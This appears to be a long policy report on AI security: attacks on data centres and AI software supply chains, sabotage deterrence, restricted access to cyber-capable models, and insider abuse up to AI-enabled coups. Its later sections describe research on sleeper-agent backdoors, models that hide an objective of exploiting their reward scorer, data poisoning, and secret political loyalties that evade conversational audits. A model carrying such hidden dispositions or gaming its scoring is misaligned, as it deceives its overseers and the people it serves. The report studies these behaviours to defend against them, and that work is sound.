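Spreading its models and chips across many sites protects a company from losing everything at once, but makes theft and damage more likely. The company can get much of the benefit of both spreading out and concentrating by running its best model at a few sites and keeping encrypted backups at several others, with the keys stored elsewhere. These backups preserve the model but don't replace lost chips.

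A data centre's power supply is an easier target than the building. In April 2013 gunmen shot at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, hitting 17 transformers and causing about $15 million in damage. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. A data centre that depends on one substation might lose grid power for a long time after such an attack, since large transformers can take two years or more to replace. Batteries and generators help with a short outage, but few sites can run all their chips on them for weeks.

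A brief power cut does much less harm. If training software saves a snapshot every three hours, a sudden cut erases an average of 90 minutes' work, and restarting takes more time.

Cooling failures are urgent because chips can overheat within minutes. Modern chips slow down or shut off to prevent damage, but an attacker who controlled the pumps and temperature sensors could keep interrupting their work. The company should keep the pump and sensor controls off the office network and fit safety switches that software cannot override. It should also test what happens when a pump or power feed fails, because cooling systems that share a controller can fail together.

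Guards and fences are designed to stop attackers on foot, not military weapons. They give some protection against someone like Seth Pendley, a Texan whom a US court sentenced in 2021 to ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He had tried to buy explosives from an undercover FBI employee.

### The Gulf strikes

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, confirmed that the Iranian drone attacks reported in March 2026 had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates. A third drone struck close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some places. Iran was retaliating for a joint US-Israeli military campaign. Its state-controlled Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to reveal how such centres supported the enemy's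 military.

AWS had planned for failures, though apparently not on this scale. It divides each region into at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that if one loses power the others can take over (WTOP News, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). That distance protects against a fire or a local power cut, but gives little protection against an enemy with enough drones to attack several zones.

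The disruption at first seemed limited, but in April AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. In September, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026)). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many of them using backups. A developer should therefore keep at least one backup in a different country or a distant region, and practise restoring a model from it. These were general cloud facilities, so their loss is weak evidence of how quickly a company could replace a site built to train frontier models.

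### Hosting models abroad

Companies build abroad for cheap power, faster permits, investment or nearby customers. The UAE, for example, is developing a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would use part of it. The strikes have made such plans riskier. The UAE is now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would resist drones better but still need power lines and cooling equipment, much of it above ground.

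A foreign site also depends on its host government, which could demand entry, pressure local staff, seize the chips or cut the power. A contract protects the site only if the government honours it. Confidential computing can make it harder for local staff to read the weights, but it cannot keep the site running.

A developer also has to decide which models it can risk exposing at a foreign site. It could serve older models abroad, especially those that open-weight models have nearly matched, and keep its best ones at home. Foreign customers would then get weaker models, or slower answers from a distant site. A host country may reasonably object if it supplies the land and electricity but never gets the best systems.

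### How trust passes between software suppliers

An attacker can get past a developer's physical and network security if the developer installs the attacker's code. Two break-ins at LiteLLM in 2026 show how this can happen. LiteLLM is free software that lets programs use models from many AI companies through one interface, and its users often give it the keys to their AI and cloud accounts.

The March attack started when a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code. LiteLLM's automated build system installed the compromised version because the developers hadn't specified ("pinned") which version to use. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that the scanner could read the credentials for publishing new releases, which were stored in the same environment. The attackers used them to publish two malicious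 versions of LiteLLM on 24 March.

The compromised LiteLLM versions were available for only about 40 minutes. But LiteLLM had about 97 million downloads a month, or roughly 90,000 in an average 40 minutes, though many of those would have been older versions. The security firm CloudSEK later estimated that the attack had exposed 2,500 organisations. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that this figure is a reconstruction of who might have installed the code, not a count of confirmed victims.

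Mercor was the first to confirm that the attack had harmed it. The start-up hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and others to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Such data can reveal what a company wants its next model to do and how it judges answers. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes from Mercor, including source code and recordings of interviews. Mercor confirmed the breach but not the amount or the contents.

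Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite* reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor, OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, Google assessed the damage, and Anthropic did not comment. Nobody has shown that the thieves obtained any company's training methods. But all four competitors relied on Mercor, which used LiteLLM, which in turn used Trivy, so none of them could have protected its material at Mercor by improving its own network.

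LiteLLM's developers pinned more of their software versions, replaced their credentials and began separating the build steps, but the October attacker got in another way. On 27 May someone had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team removed the file and noted that the key needed cancelling, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key and found a token that gave full control of LiteLLM's code. This account comes from Wang (2026), *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

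The attacker then stole the tokens of two engineers. Publishing a release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the team had relaxed the rule that week to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with the other. Multi-party authorisation protects against a rogue employee only if the approvals really come from different people. Requiring a physical device for each approver would have made this much harder, although the attacker could have used the token to remove the rule altogether.

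Users downloaded the October version about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz (cited in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of publishing it, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

A company that waited three days before installing any update would have avoided the malicious versions in both cases, since they lasted 40 minutes in March and about two hours in October. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and AI models can now quickly turn a published fix into an attack. Companies should install urgent fixes without the three-day wait once someone has read the change and tested it on an isolated machine.

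A developer also needs a list of the outside software, models and datasets it uses, often called a bill of materials. The security team can use the list to check within minutes whether a compromised version is in use, though the list won't stop an attack. It should include add-ons for AI agents. In February 2026 the security firm Koi found 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700 in one marketplace, or nearly 8%, according to FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

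A contract with a supplier like Mercor can require prompt notice of a break-in and deletion of old data, but sending the supplier less is safer. A developer can split a sensitive project between suppliers so that none sees its whole purpose, and compare samples of the returned data to catch tampering. Splitting the work costs more and makes quality harder to control, so it makes sense mainly for projects that would reveal a new method.

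### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a bid for dominance?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks and his co-authors consider a state that tries to build AI far beyond human ability before anyone else. The state could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and the AI could endanger everyone if it didn't. Rivals would have strong reasons to stop the project in either case, and they could spy on it, corrupt its training, hack its power and cooling systems or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A state that expects this response should decide not to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine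 of mutual assured destruction. They suggest making this deterrence more stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke a response, allowing some inspection and building large data centres away from cities.

Deterrence depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they would. Satellites can spot large buildings, but a better algorithm might let a state advance quickly without building anything new. Rivals could miss such an advance, or attack a harmless project by mistake. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that deterrence needs clearer and earlier red lines.

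Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information. A government may hold back if it thinks discovery is merely likely, and a large AI project gives spies many people and devices to target. This is a fair answer for a project with thousands of staff, but less convincing for an AI system that improves itself in a few weeks inside an existing data centre.

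Escalation is a more serious problem. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first. If the target has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres could start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Supporters can answer that a state would try covert sabotage well before bombing. But the target might not recognise the sabotage as a warning, and could repair the damage and carry on.

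The Gulf strikes show that a state will attack an American company's data centres, which many people might once have doubted. They are limited evidence of what a state would do to stop a research project in peacetime, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun. The strikes also did not deter the companies concerned from developing AI.

Spreading computing across many sites makes sabotage less reliable. A rival with an 80% chance of disabling any one site would have only about an 11% chance of disabling all ten sites of a dispersed project. It might not need to disable them all, because losing eight would still slow the project greatly. Training across distant sites is also harder to begin with. Still, the owner could keep backups and resume after an attack. If the rival is two years behind and each attack causes a six-month delay, it would need four successful attacks just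 to catch up, while the owner improved its defences after each one.

Many security experts would rather deter sabotage. The ranking by Gekker and colleagues placed a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance. This conflicts with MAIM, which requires each side's projects to remain vulnerable. If a country protected its data centres so well that no rival could disrupt them, it would remove the threat meant to restrain it. A rival that saw this coming might attack before the protection was finished.

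Stronger protection against theft is easier to reconcile with MAIM, since a company can guard its model weights closely while its power lines remain open to attack by a rival state. But terrorists and criminals could attack those lines too, and they have no AI projects of their own to lose.

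## Sharing restricted cyber systems with defenders

Even a well-guarded model gives hospitals, utilities and software firms only a few months to prepare before rivals match it, and they need the model's help to use that time well. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever has it first, whether to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it or to exploit it before anyone else knows it exists. The company that holds the model has to choose who gets it, when, and with which safeguards removed. Restricted release means offering a model, or its strongest functions, only to approved users.

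### Who gets access, and on what terms

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic (2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations had access at first, and in June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group includes power, water and healthcare organisations, and many suppliers of software that other organisations depend on.

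Anthropic selects organisations mainly by how much harm an attack on their software would do. It estimates that, for most of the partners added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner must also meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement does not describe. Anthropic discussed the expansion with the US government but made the choice itself. It said in June that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. Glasswing therefore depends mainly on choosing trustworthy users.

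OpenAI began its own scheme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In August it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Filters outside a model can block a request, or the model itself can refuse it because of its training. Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time, while Red also offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less.

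OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% through Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue made almost no difference to this kind of work, but it may help with the more common tasks it is meant for, such as analysing malicious software or responding to a break-in, which the test did not cover.

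OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra more cautiously. Fortune (2026) reports that the first testers with access to its full cyber abilities included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies. By the end of November, OpenAI had given organisations in Daybreak Red access to Astra with fewer refusals. The public version can still review code and help fix it.

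| Programme | Who can get in | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Mythos Preview, unreleased when the programme began |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments that apply | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models, but normally not on Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
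| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |

OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the planned use and how much the applicant could strengthen cyber defence more widely. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and cannot resell their access. An organisation's administrator must turn on the reduced safeguards for particular staff or projects. OpenAI makes the final decision, and buying its products does not guarantee approval. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon's cloud also need OpenAI's approval, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

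### What Anthropic has found and what others have fixed

Anthropic also uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It reports the flaws to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, and publishes running totals of reports and fixes on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). An email from an Oracle engineer records the May figures (Coopersmith, 2026, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

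| Anthropic's count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers have fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Most of the possible flaws have not yet been checked. By November, six outside security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, to be real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "real" findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix. The rate therefore shows that the model seldom invents a bug, but it is a weaker measure of how many reports are worth a maintainer's time.

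Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 findings through these firms by November. It sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without the same check. Some of the confirmed findings it has not reported are duplicates, but the company says many are real bugs it lacks the capacity to report. A list of unfixed flaws in widely used software would be very valuable to a thief, so Anthropic has to guard it almost as carefully as the model.

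Anthropic publishes a ledger that lets outsiders check some of its claims without seeing the flaws. Each entry is a hash, a short code calculated from the full report of a flaw. Changing a single word of the report would produce a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and check it against the ledger. A match proves that the report existed when Anthropic recorded the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that anyone fixed it.

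The most detailed outside check comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 CVEs (public records of known flaws) that the company can trace to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published during the year. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442. Its researcher Patrick Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but attackers would also have used few of the flaws if the head start had worked and defenders had fixed them first.

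VulnCheck found 217 fixes in the ledger, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted a mismatch in September, when the figures were 202 and 421. The gap has since almost doubled, and the published figures do not explain it. In June, security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Outsiders can now check more using the ledger, but they still cannot determine how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

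Claude also overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. Among flaws that had both ratings in the ledger in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that open-source projects can opt into, and VulnCheck says it leaves more of the checking to them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of its 34 published reports by November. They decided that 19 were not security flaws and the other six were minor. One project cannot represent hundreds, but the result shows how a search that takes little effort to run can create a lot of work for maintainers.

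### OpenAI's results, and the time it takes to fix a flaw

OpenAI has published less about what happens after it finds a flaw. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber and said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped them write working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

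Accounts of the fixes conflict. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a report that the software's owners had fixed everything. UA.News reports only that Firefox's maker had started to issue fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux developers details of 304 critical flaws with proposed repairs. The second account is more plausible because a proposed repair still has to be accepted. No independent count like VulnCheck's exists for OpenAI's discoveries.

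Companies can fix flaws much faster in code they control because they don't have to persuade anyone else to accept the repairs. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that his company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Large software makers also have security teams that can act quickly. Anthropic says that fixes are available for the flaws that an unreleased research model found in Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, including 62 CVEs in Chrome. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* notes that nobody has independently repeated the tests.

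The only published average for the time to fix a flaw is two weeks, which the website devtake attributes to Anthropic's May update. That figure is probably too optimistic, because Glasswing was then about six weeks old and an average over finished repairs would leave out every flaw that was going to take months. A better measure would track all the flaws reported in one month and record how many remained open after 30, 90 and 180 days.

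### How much a head start helps

Suppose that defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months. After three months, half are still open, and after six months a quarter are. In general,

share still open = 0.5^(months ÷ 3).

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber work. If rivals catch up after four months, about 40% of the systems are still open, compared with about 20% after seven months. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

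| Assumption | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining systems patched every 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| Half patched every 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| Patching starts 2 months late | 63% | 31% |
| A fifth of systems can never be patched | 52% | 36% |

The last row matters most for hospitals and factories, which often run old machines whose makers no longer supply fixes. These organisations may have to disconnect or replace the machines. A longer lead would help only if they used the time to do so.

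If the model were stolen, defenders would lose their head start early. Fixes also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, as in the October experiment with Firefox. The most dangerous period for any one flaw may therefore start when the fix comes out, even if rivals' models still can't find the flaw by themselves.

Rivals' models may also find flaws that the defenders' model misses. If the defenders' model finds only 70% of the flaws a rival's model will find, and fixes for those reach 80% of systems, defenders have removed 56% of the danger. The other 44% remains, although counting only known flaws would give a figure of 20%.

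Judging by the figures for open-source software, the example may be too hopeful. Seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Many of those reports were recent, so the share should rise. But Anthropic counts a flaw as fixed once the maintainer releases a patch, even if users have not installed it.

More people to write and check repairs would probably help more than finding another few thousand flaws. In November, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported remained unfixed. If each repair took four hours, fixing them all would take about 17,800 hours, or a year's work for ten people. That would cost an AI company very little. But the flaws are spread across hundreds of projects, and someone who doesn't know a project's code can easily break it. Paying existing maintainers may therefore work better than hiring a central team.

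Both companies have taken some steps towards this. Anthropic says it includes a proposed fix when it can, and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. But credits pay for using OpenAI's models, and a salary may help a maintainer with 50 unread reports more.

### When access leaks, fails or disappears

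In April 2026, the month Glasswing began, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. This does less damage than theft of the weights because the company can close the account once it notices, but the intruder still knows about any flaws they have already found.

The more users a company approves, the harder leaks are to prevent. Suppose each approved user has a 0.1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, and the risks are independent. With 200 users, there is an 18% chance of at least one leak in a year. With 5,000 users, the chance is over 99%. A company may be able to avoid leaks if its programme is small, but in a large one it has to detect them quickly and limit what each account can do.

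Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key. GPT-6 Cyber users who connect their own software to the model must also do so from approved internet addresses. These measures make a stolen password much less useful, but they don't stop an approved user from misusing the model. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring to address that risk, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions. Monitoring the model's actions, such as which machines it contacts, is a sensible second check.

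Approved users also have complaints. Many defenders found that leading models refused too much legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some researchers also say that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Their complaint is reasonable for tasks that an open model can already do. For the hardest tasks, where Astra is still ahead, the restriction also denies attackers a capability they can't get elsewhere.

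Organisations outside the programmes have a stronger case. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the best cyber tools. Glasswing has roughly 200 members, or about 0.1% of those who will need the tools if the total is only 200,000. Many others benefit indirectly, because a repair by one large supplier can protect millions of users. But a town's water utility that runs its own unusual software gets no such help, and a government cannot do much for its utilities if the company that holds the model has admitted nobody from that country.

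Defenders who get access can also lose it. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, lasted roughly 18 days in June 2026. If a similar pause stopped all patching in the earlier example, the share of systems still unpatched after four months would rise from 40% to about 45%. Defenders should keep a second model ready, even if it is weaker. A company or government that orders a suspension should say so publicly and give the reason, so that users know whom to ask for an exception.

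### Three ways to decide who gets access

AI companies now choose which defenders get access, and the best argument for this is that they can act quickly. They know what their models can do, see how customers use them and can cut off an account within minutes. Anthropic had about 50 organisations using Mythos Preview as soon as it announced the programme, which a new public body would have struggled to match.

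The best argument against letting AI companies choose who gets access is their conflict of interest. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to favour large customers over the organisations that need help most. Early access can also distort competition. Glasswing's named launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, and only one bank, JPMorganChase. Rivals left out of the first group had no independent body to appeal to. Anthropic may still have chosen well, since a flaw in widely used security software can expose thousands of customers, but the companies left out have to rely on Anthropic's own assurance that it did.

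A public body could give priority to organisations that serve many people but spend little on AI, publish its criteria and hear appeals. However, governments also hack, and some keep flaws secret for their own use. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for years. Its tool for exploiting the flaw then leaked, and the WannaCry attack of 2017 used it and disrupted British hospitals. A body that decides who receives a flaw-finding model should therefore be separate from the agencies that would like to exploit those flaws. A national body would also tend to put its own country first, so allies would need a say in its decisions or a share of the places.

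Wide release avoids having to choose who gets access. Small firms and poor countries get the model on the same day as everyone else, and no company or official can use access as a favour. It also lets many more people look for flaws in obscure software. But attackers get the model that day too, before anyone has fixed the flaws it can find. In the earlier example, every system would still be open to attack. Wide release makes most sense when open-weight models can already do the same work, because a restriction then mainly slows down the people who obey it.

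Who should decide which defenders get access depends on how new the ability is. In the first weeks only the company can act quickly enough, and it should start with the makers of widely used software, whose repairs protect the most people. After that, a public body could reserve places for hospitals, utilities and maintainers, and hear appeals from those the company turned down. The company should also say at the start what would end the restriction, for example an open-weight model matching its own on an independent test. Otherwise it could keep a profitable restriction in place long after the security reason has gone.

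## Preventing abuse by those in charge

The people who choose which defenders may use a restricted model can also use it themselves, often months earlier and without its safeguards. Vetting, locked rooms and network limits do little to restrain them, because their access is authorized. For example, an executive could have engineers break into a competitor's email or train the next model to favour the company's friends.

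The gravest abuse would be a seizure of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper covers coups by heads of state and military leaders as well as by the leaders of AI companies.

### How a small group might take power

Anyone who tries to take over a country needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the ministries running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. When Wolfgang Kapp and a group of rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920, civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within days.

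Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could remove the check that comes from leaders needing other people's cooperation. A leader who can give the work to AI systems needs far fewer people, so fewer could refuse or expose the plot. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each person who knows of a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 1,000 people would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that needs 20 would stay secret about 82% of the time.

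A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into a model, to serve a particular person or group. Someone inside an AI company could plant one in a model that ministries and armies later buy. The loyalty might also spread to later models, because models now help to build their successors. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

Finally, a small group may have exclusive access to the best model. The group's opponents would be unable to match the model's hacking, planning and persuasion, and might not know the model existed.

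The argument's historical starting point is fairly secure. The other premises are partly empirical, but each also depends on something that nobody has observed.

| Premise | What people have observed | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people who could refuse | AI writes most of the code at one leading company | Whether AI could replace soldiers, police and officials, and whether institutions would let it |
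| Models can carry secret loyalties | Researchers have planted narrow ones in small models | Whether anyone could plant a broad one in a frontier model unnoticed |
| A small group has exclusive access | Companies use their best models before the public can | Whether a lead of some months is enough to overpower a state |

### Rivals, courts, armies and the limits of AI

Competition among AI companies is an obstacle to a plotter at any one of them, because several have models of similar strength and defenders would use the others. Davidson and his co-authors argue that one company could still pull far ahead if AI starts to speed up AI research. A head of state might also gain control of several companies' models at once, so competition is a better safeguard against a chief executive than against a head of state.

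Courts can freeze a company's accounts, seize its records and jail its managers. But a judge can act only after someone brings a case, and few outsiders see how a company uses an internal model, which is one reason whistleblower protection matters. Courts also rely on police to enforce their orders, which is enough against a company in a working democracy but may not be if those plotting to misuse the model already control the police.

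Armies are a bigger obstacle for an AI company, which has no soldiers of its own. Davidson and his co-authors therefore worry most about what happens once armed forces rely on AI. If one supplier's models ran a large share of a country's weapons and communications, a hidden loyalty in those models could matter more than the loyalty of the country's generals. Governments can avoid this by buying from several suppliers and keeping people in the chain of command, and armies will remain an obstacle as long as they do.

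Today's AI may not be good enough to carry out such a coup. A plot that needs 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, would work only 36% of the time, and a failed step could expose it. This is a good reason to doubt that a coup could happen now, but it is the objection most likely to weaken as AI improves. At 99.8% per step, the same plot would succeed 90% of the time.

Nobody can reliably estimate how likely a coup is. The safeguards against one would also catch lesser abuses that are much more likely, such as spying on a critic or trading on stolen information, so a company has reason to adopt them even if its directors think a coup is far-fetched.

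### Planting and finding hidden dispositions

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and training against examples of it could teach a model to hide it better. Other researchers later found that a simple check of these models' internal activity could detect the behaviour, but it is unclear whether the check would work on a model trained to evade it.

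In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told it. One team trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used to train it. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that the scorer gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four other teams then looked for the objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth could only send the model requests, as a customer would, and failed.

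Planting a simple behaviour in a model takes surprisingly little data. Also in 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and that the larger of these models did not need noticeably more. If those documents were hidden among 100 million others, a checker would have to read about 1.2 million at random for a 95% chance of seeing one. But producing gibberish after a phrase is a much simpler behaviour than serving someone's interests.

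Lamerton and Roger (2026) came closer to the real concern in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained versions of Qwen, an open-weight model, to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the trigger, and at most 1% of those about a different politician. The models otherwise behaved normally.

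They then audited the models through conversation alone. Auditors who did not know which politician the model served found nothing with any of five standard techniques, even when they knew what kind of user triggered the loyalty. Once they knew who the politician was, the techniques succeeded in 0–17% of attempts, depending on the technique and the model. An automated auditing agent did no better without the politician's name.

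Audits can also lead to false accusations. When the auditing agent knew both the politician and the trigger, it elicited the loyal behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of audits, but it also got answers that looked loyal from the ordinary version of that model in 70%. Auditors therefore need the ordinary version for comparison, and the developer may be the only one who has it.

Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had a small Claude model read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rate how worrying each one was. The model picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it also raised more false alarms at that level. With that share of poisoned data, a sample of 100 has a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned example. But a sample that size would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents among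 100 million, so the model would have to read more than a million documents to have the same chance of seeing one.

Researchers planted all of these traits to study them. The experiments show that hidden dispositions are possible and that conversation is a poor way to find them, but they don't measure how common such dispositions are. There is no publicly known case of a secret loyalty in a released model. The largest model in the 2026 experiment had 32 billion weights, a small fraction of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. A broader loyalty might be harder to plant, but it would also appear in more situations, giving auditors more chances to notice it.

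For now, an auditor should ask for the weights and the training data. But the people who might have planted a hidden loyalty in the model also control the data. They could train the model on one dataset and show the auditor a clean version, so the company needs a record of exactly which data each training run used.

### Safeguards inside the company

Four safeguards would make abuse harder to carry out or hide. The first is a ban on unlogged use of "helpful-only" models, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Researchers need these models to measure the worst a system can do, so a complete ban would be impractical. Instead, the company can run them only on approved machines and record who used them, why, and what they asked.

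Reviewing the logs is manageable. If 200 researchers each had 50 sessions a week, and software flagged 1% of them, reviewers would have 100 sessions to read each week, which would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each. The software should not be a model that the same researchers trained, because it could share a loyalty they had planted in their other models. The logs also have to be tamper-evident, so that even the chief executive cannot delete an entry without leaving a trace.

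Multi-party authorisation should cover any change to what a model is trained to do, including changes to the written goals, the scoring that rewards good answers, and the data. A single unreviewed change can affect every copy of the model. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and had bypassed its review process. Users noticed within hours because the change was crude, but a subtle change made during training could go unnoticed for much longer.

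The approvers need to be independent of each other. Two engineers who report to the same executive offer little protection against that executive, so one approver should answer to the board or to someone outside the company. They should approve a hash of the final dataset, and the training system should not start if the data doesn't match it. This would slow down researchers who change their data every day. A sensible compromise is to exempt small experiments and require approval for any model that other staff will use.

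The third safeguard is a set of published behaviour rules that also apply to internal models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public description of how the model should behave, requires Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But the version Anthropic published in January 2026 covers only its mainline, general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. Outsiders need to know about these exceptions, so the rules should list each kind of exempt model, its purpose and who approved it.

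Publishing the rules also lets auditors test whether a company follows them. According to Transformer, an Illinois law will require outside audits from January 2028 of whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not of whether those plans are adequate, so a company with a vague plan will pass easily. Strict rules may lead a model to mistake an ordinary order for an abuse of power. It is safer for the model to decline and record the request than to act against its managers, because a mistaken refusal only causes some delay.

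Someone should review unusual use of the company's own chips. If an executive at a company with 500,000 chips secretly diverted 1% of them, those 5,000 chips could run about 140 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. A reviewer who compares running jobs with approved projects should notice that many chips being used for unapproved work.

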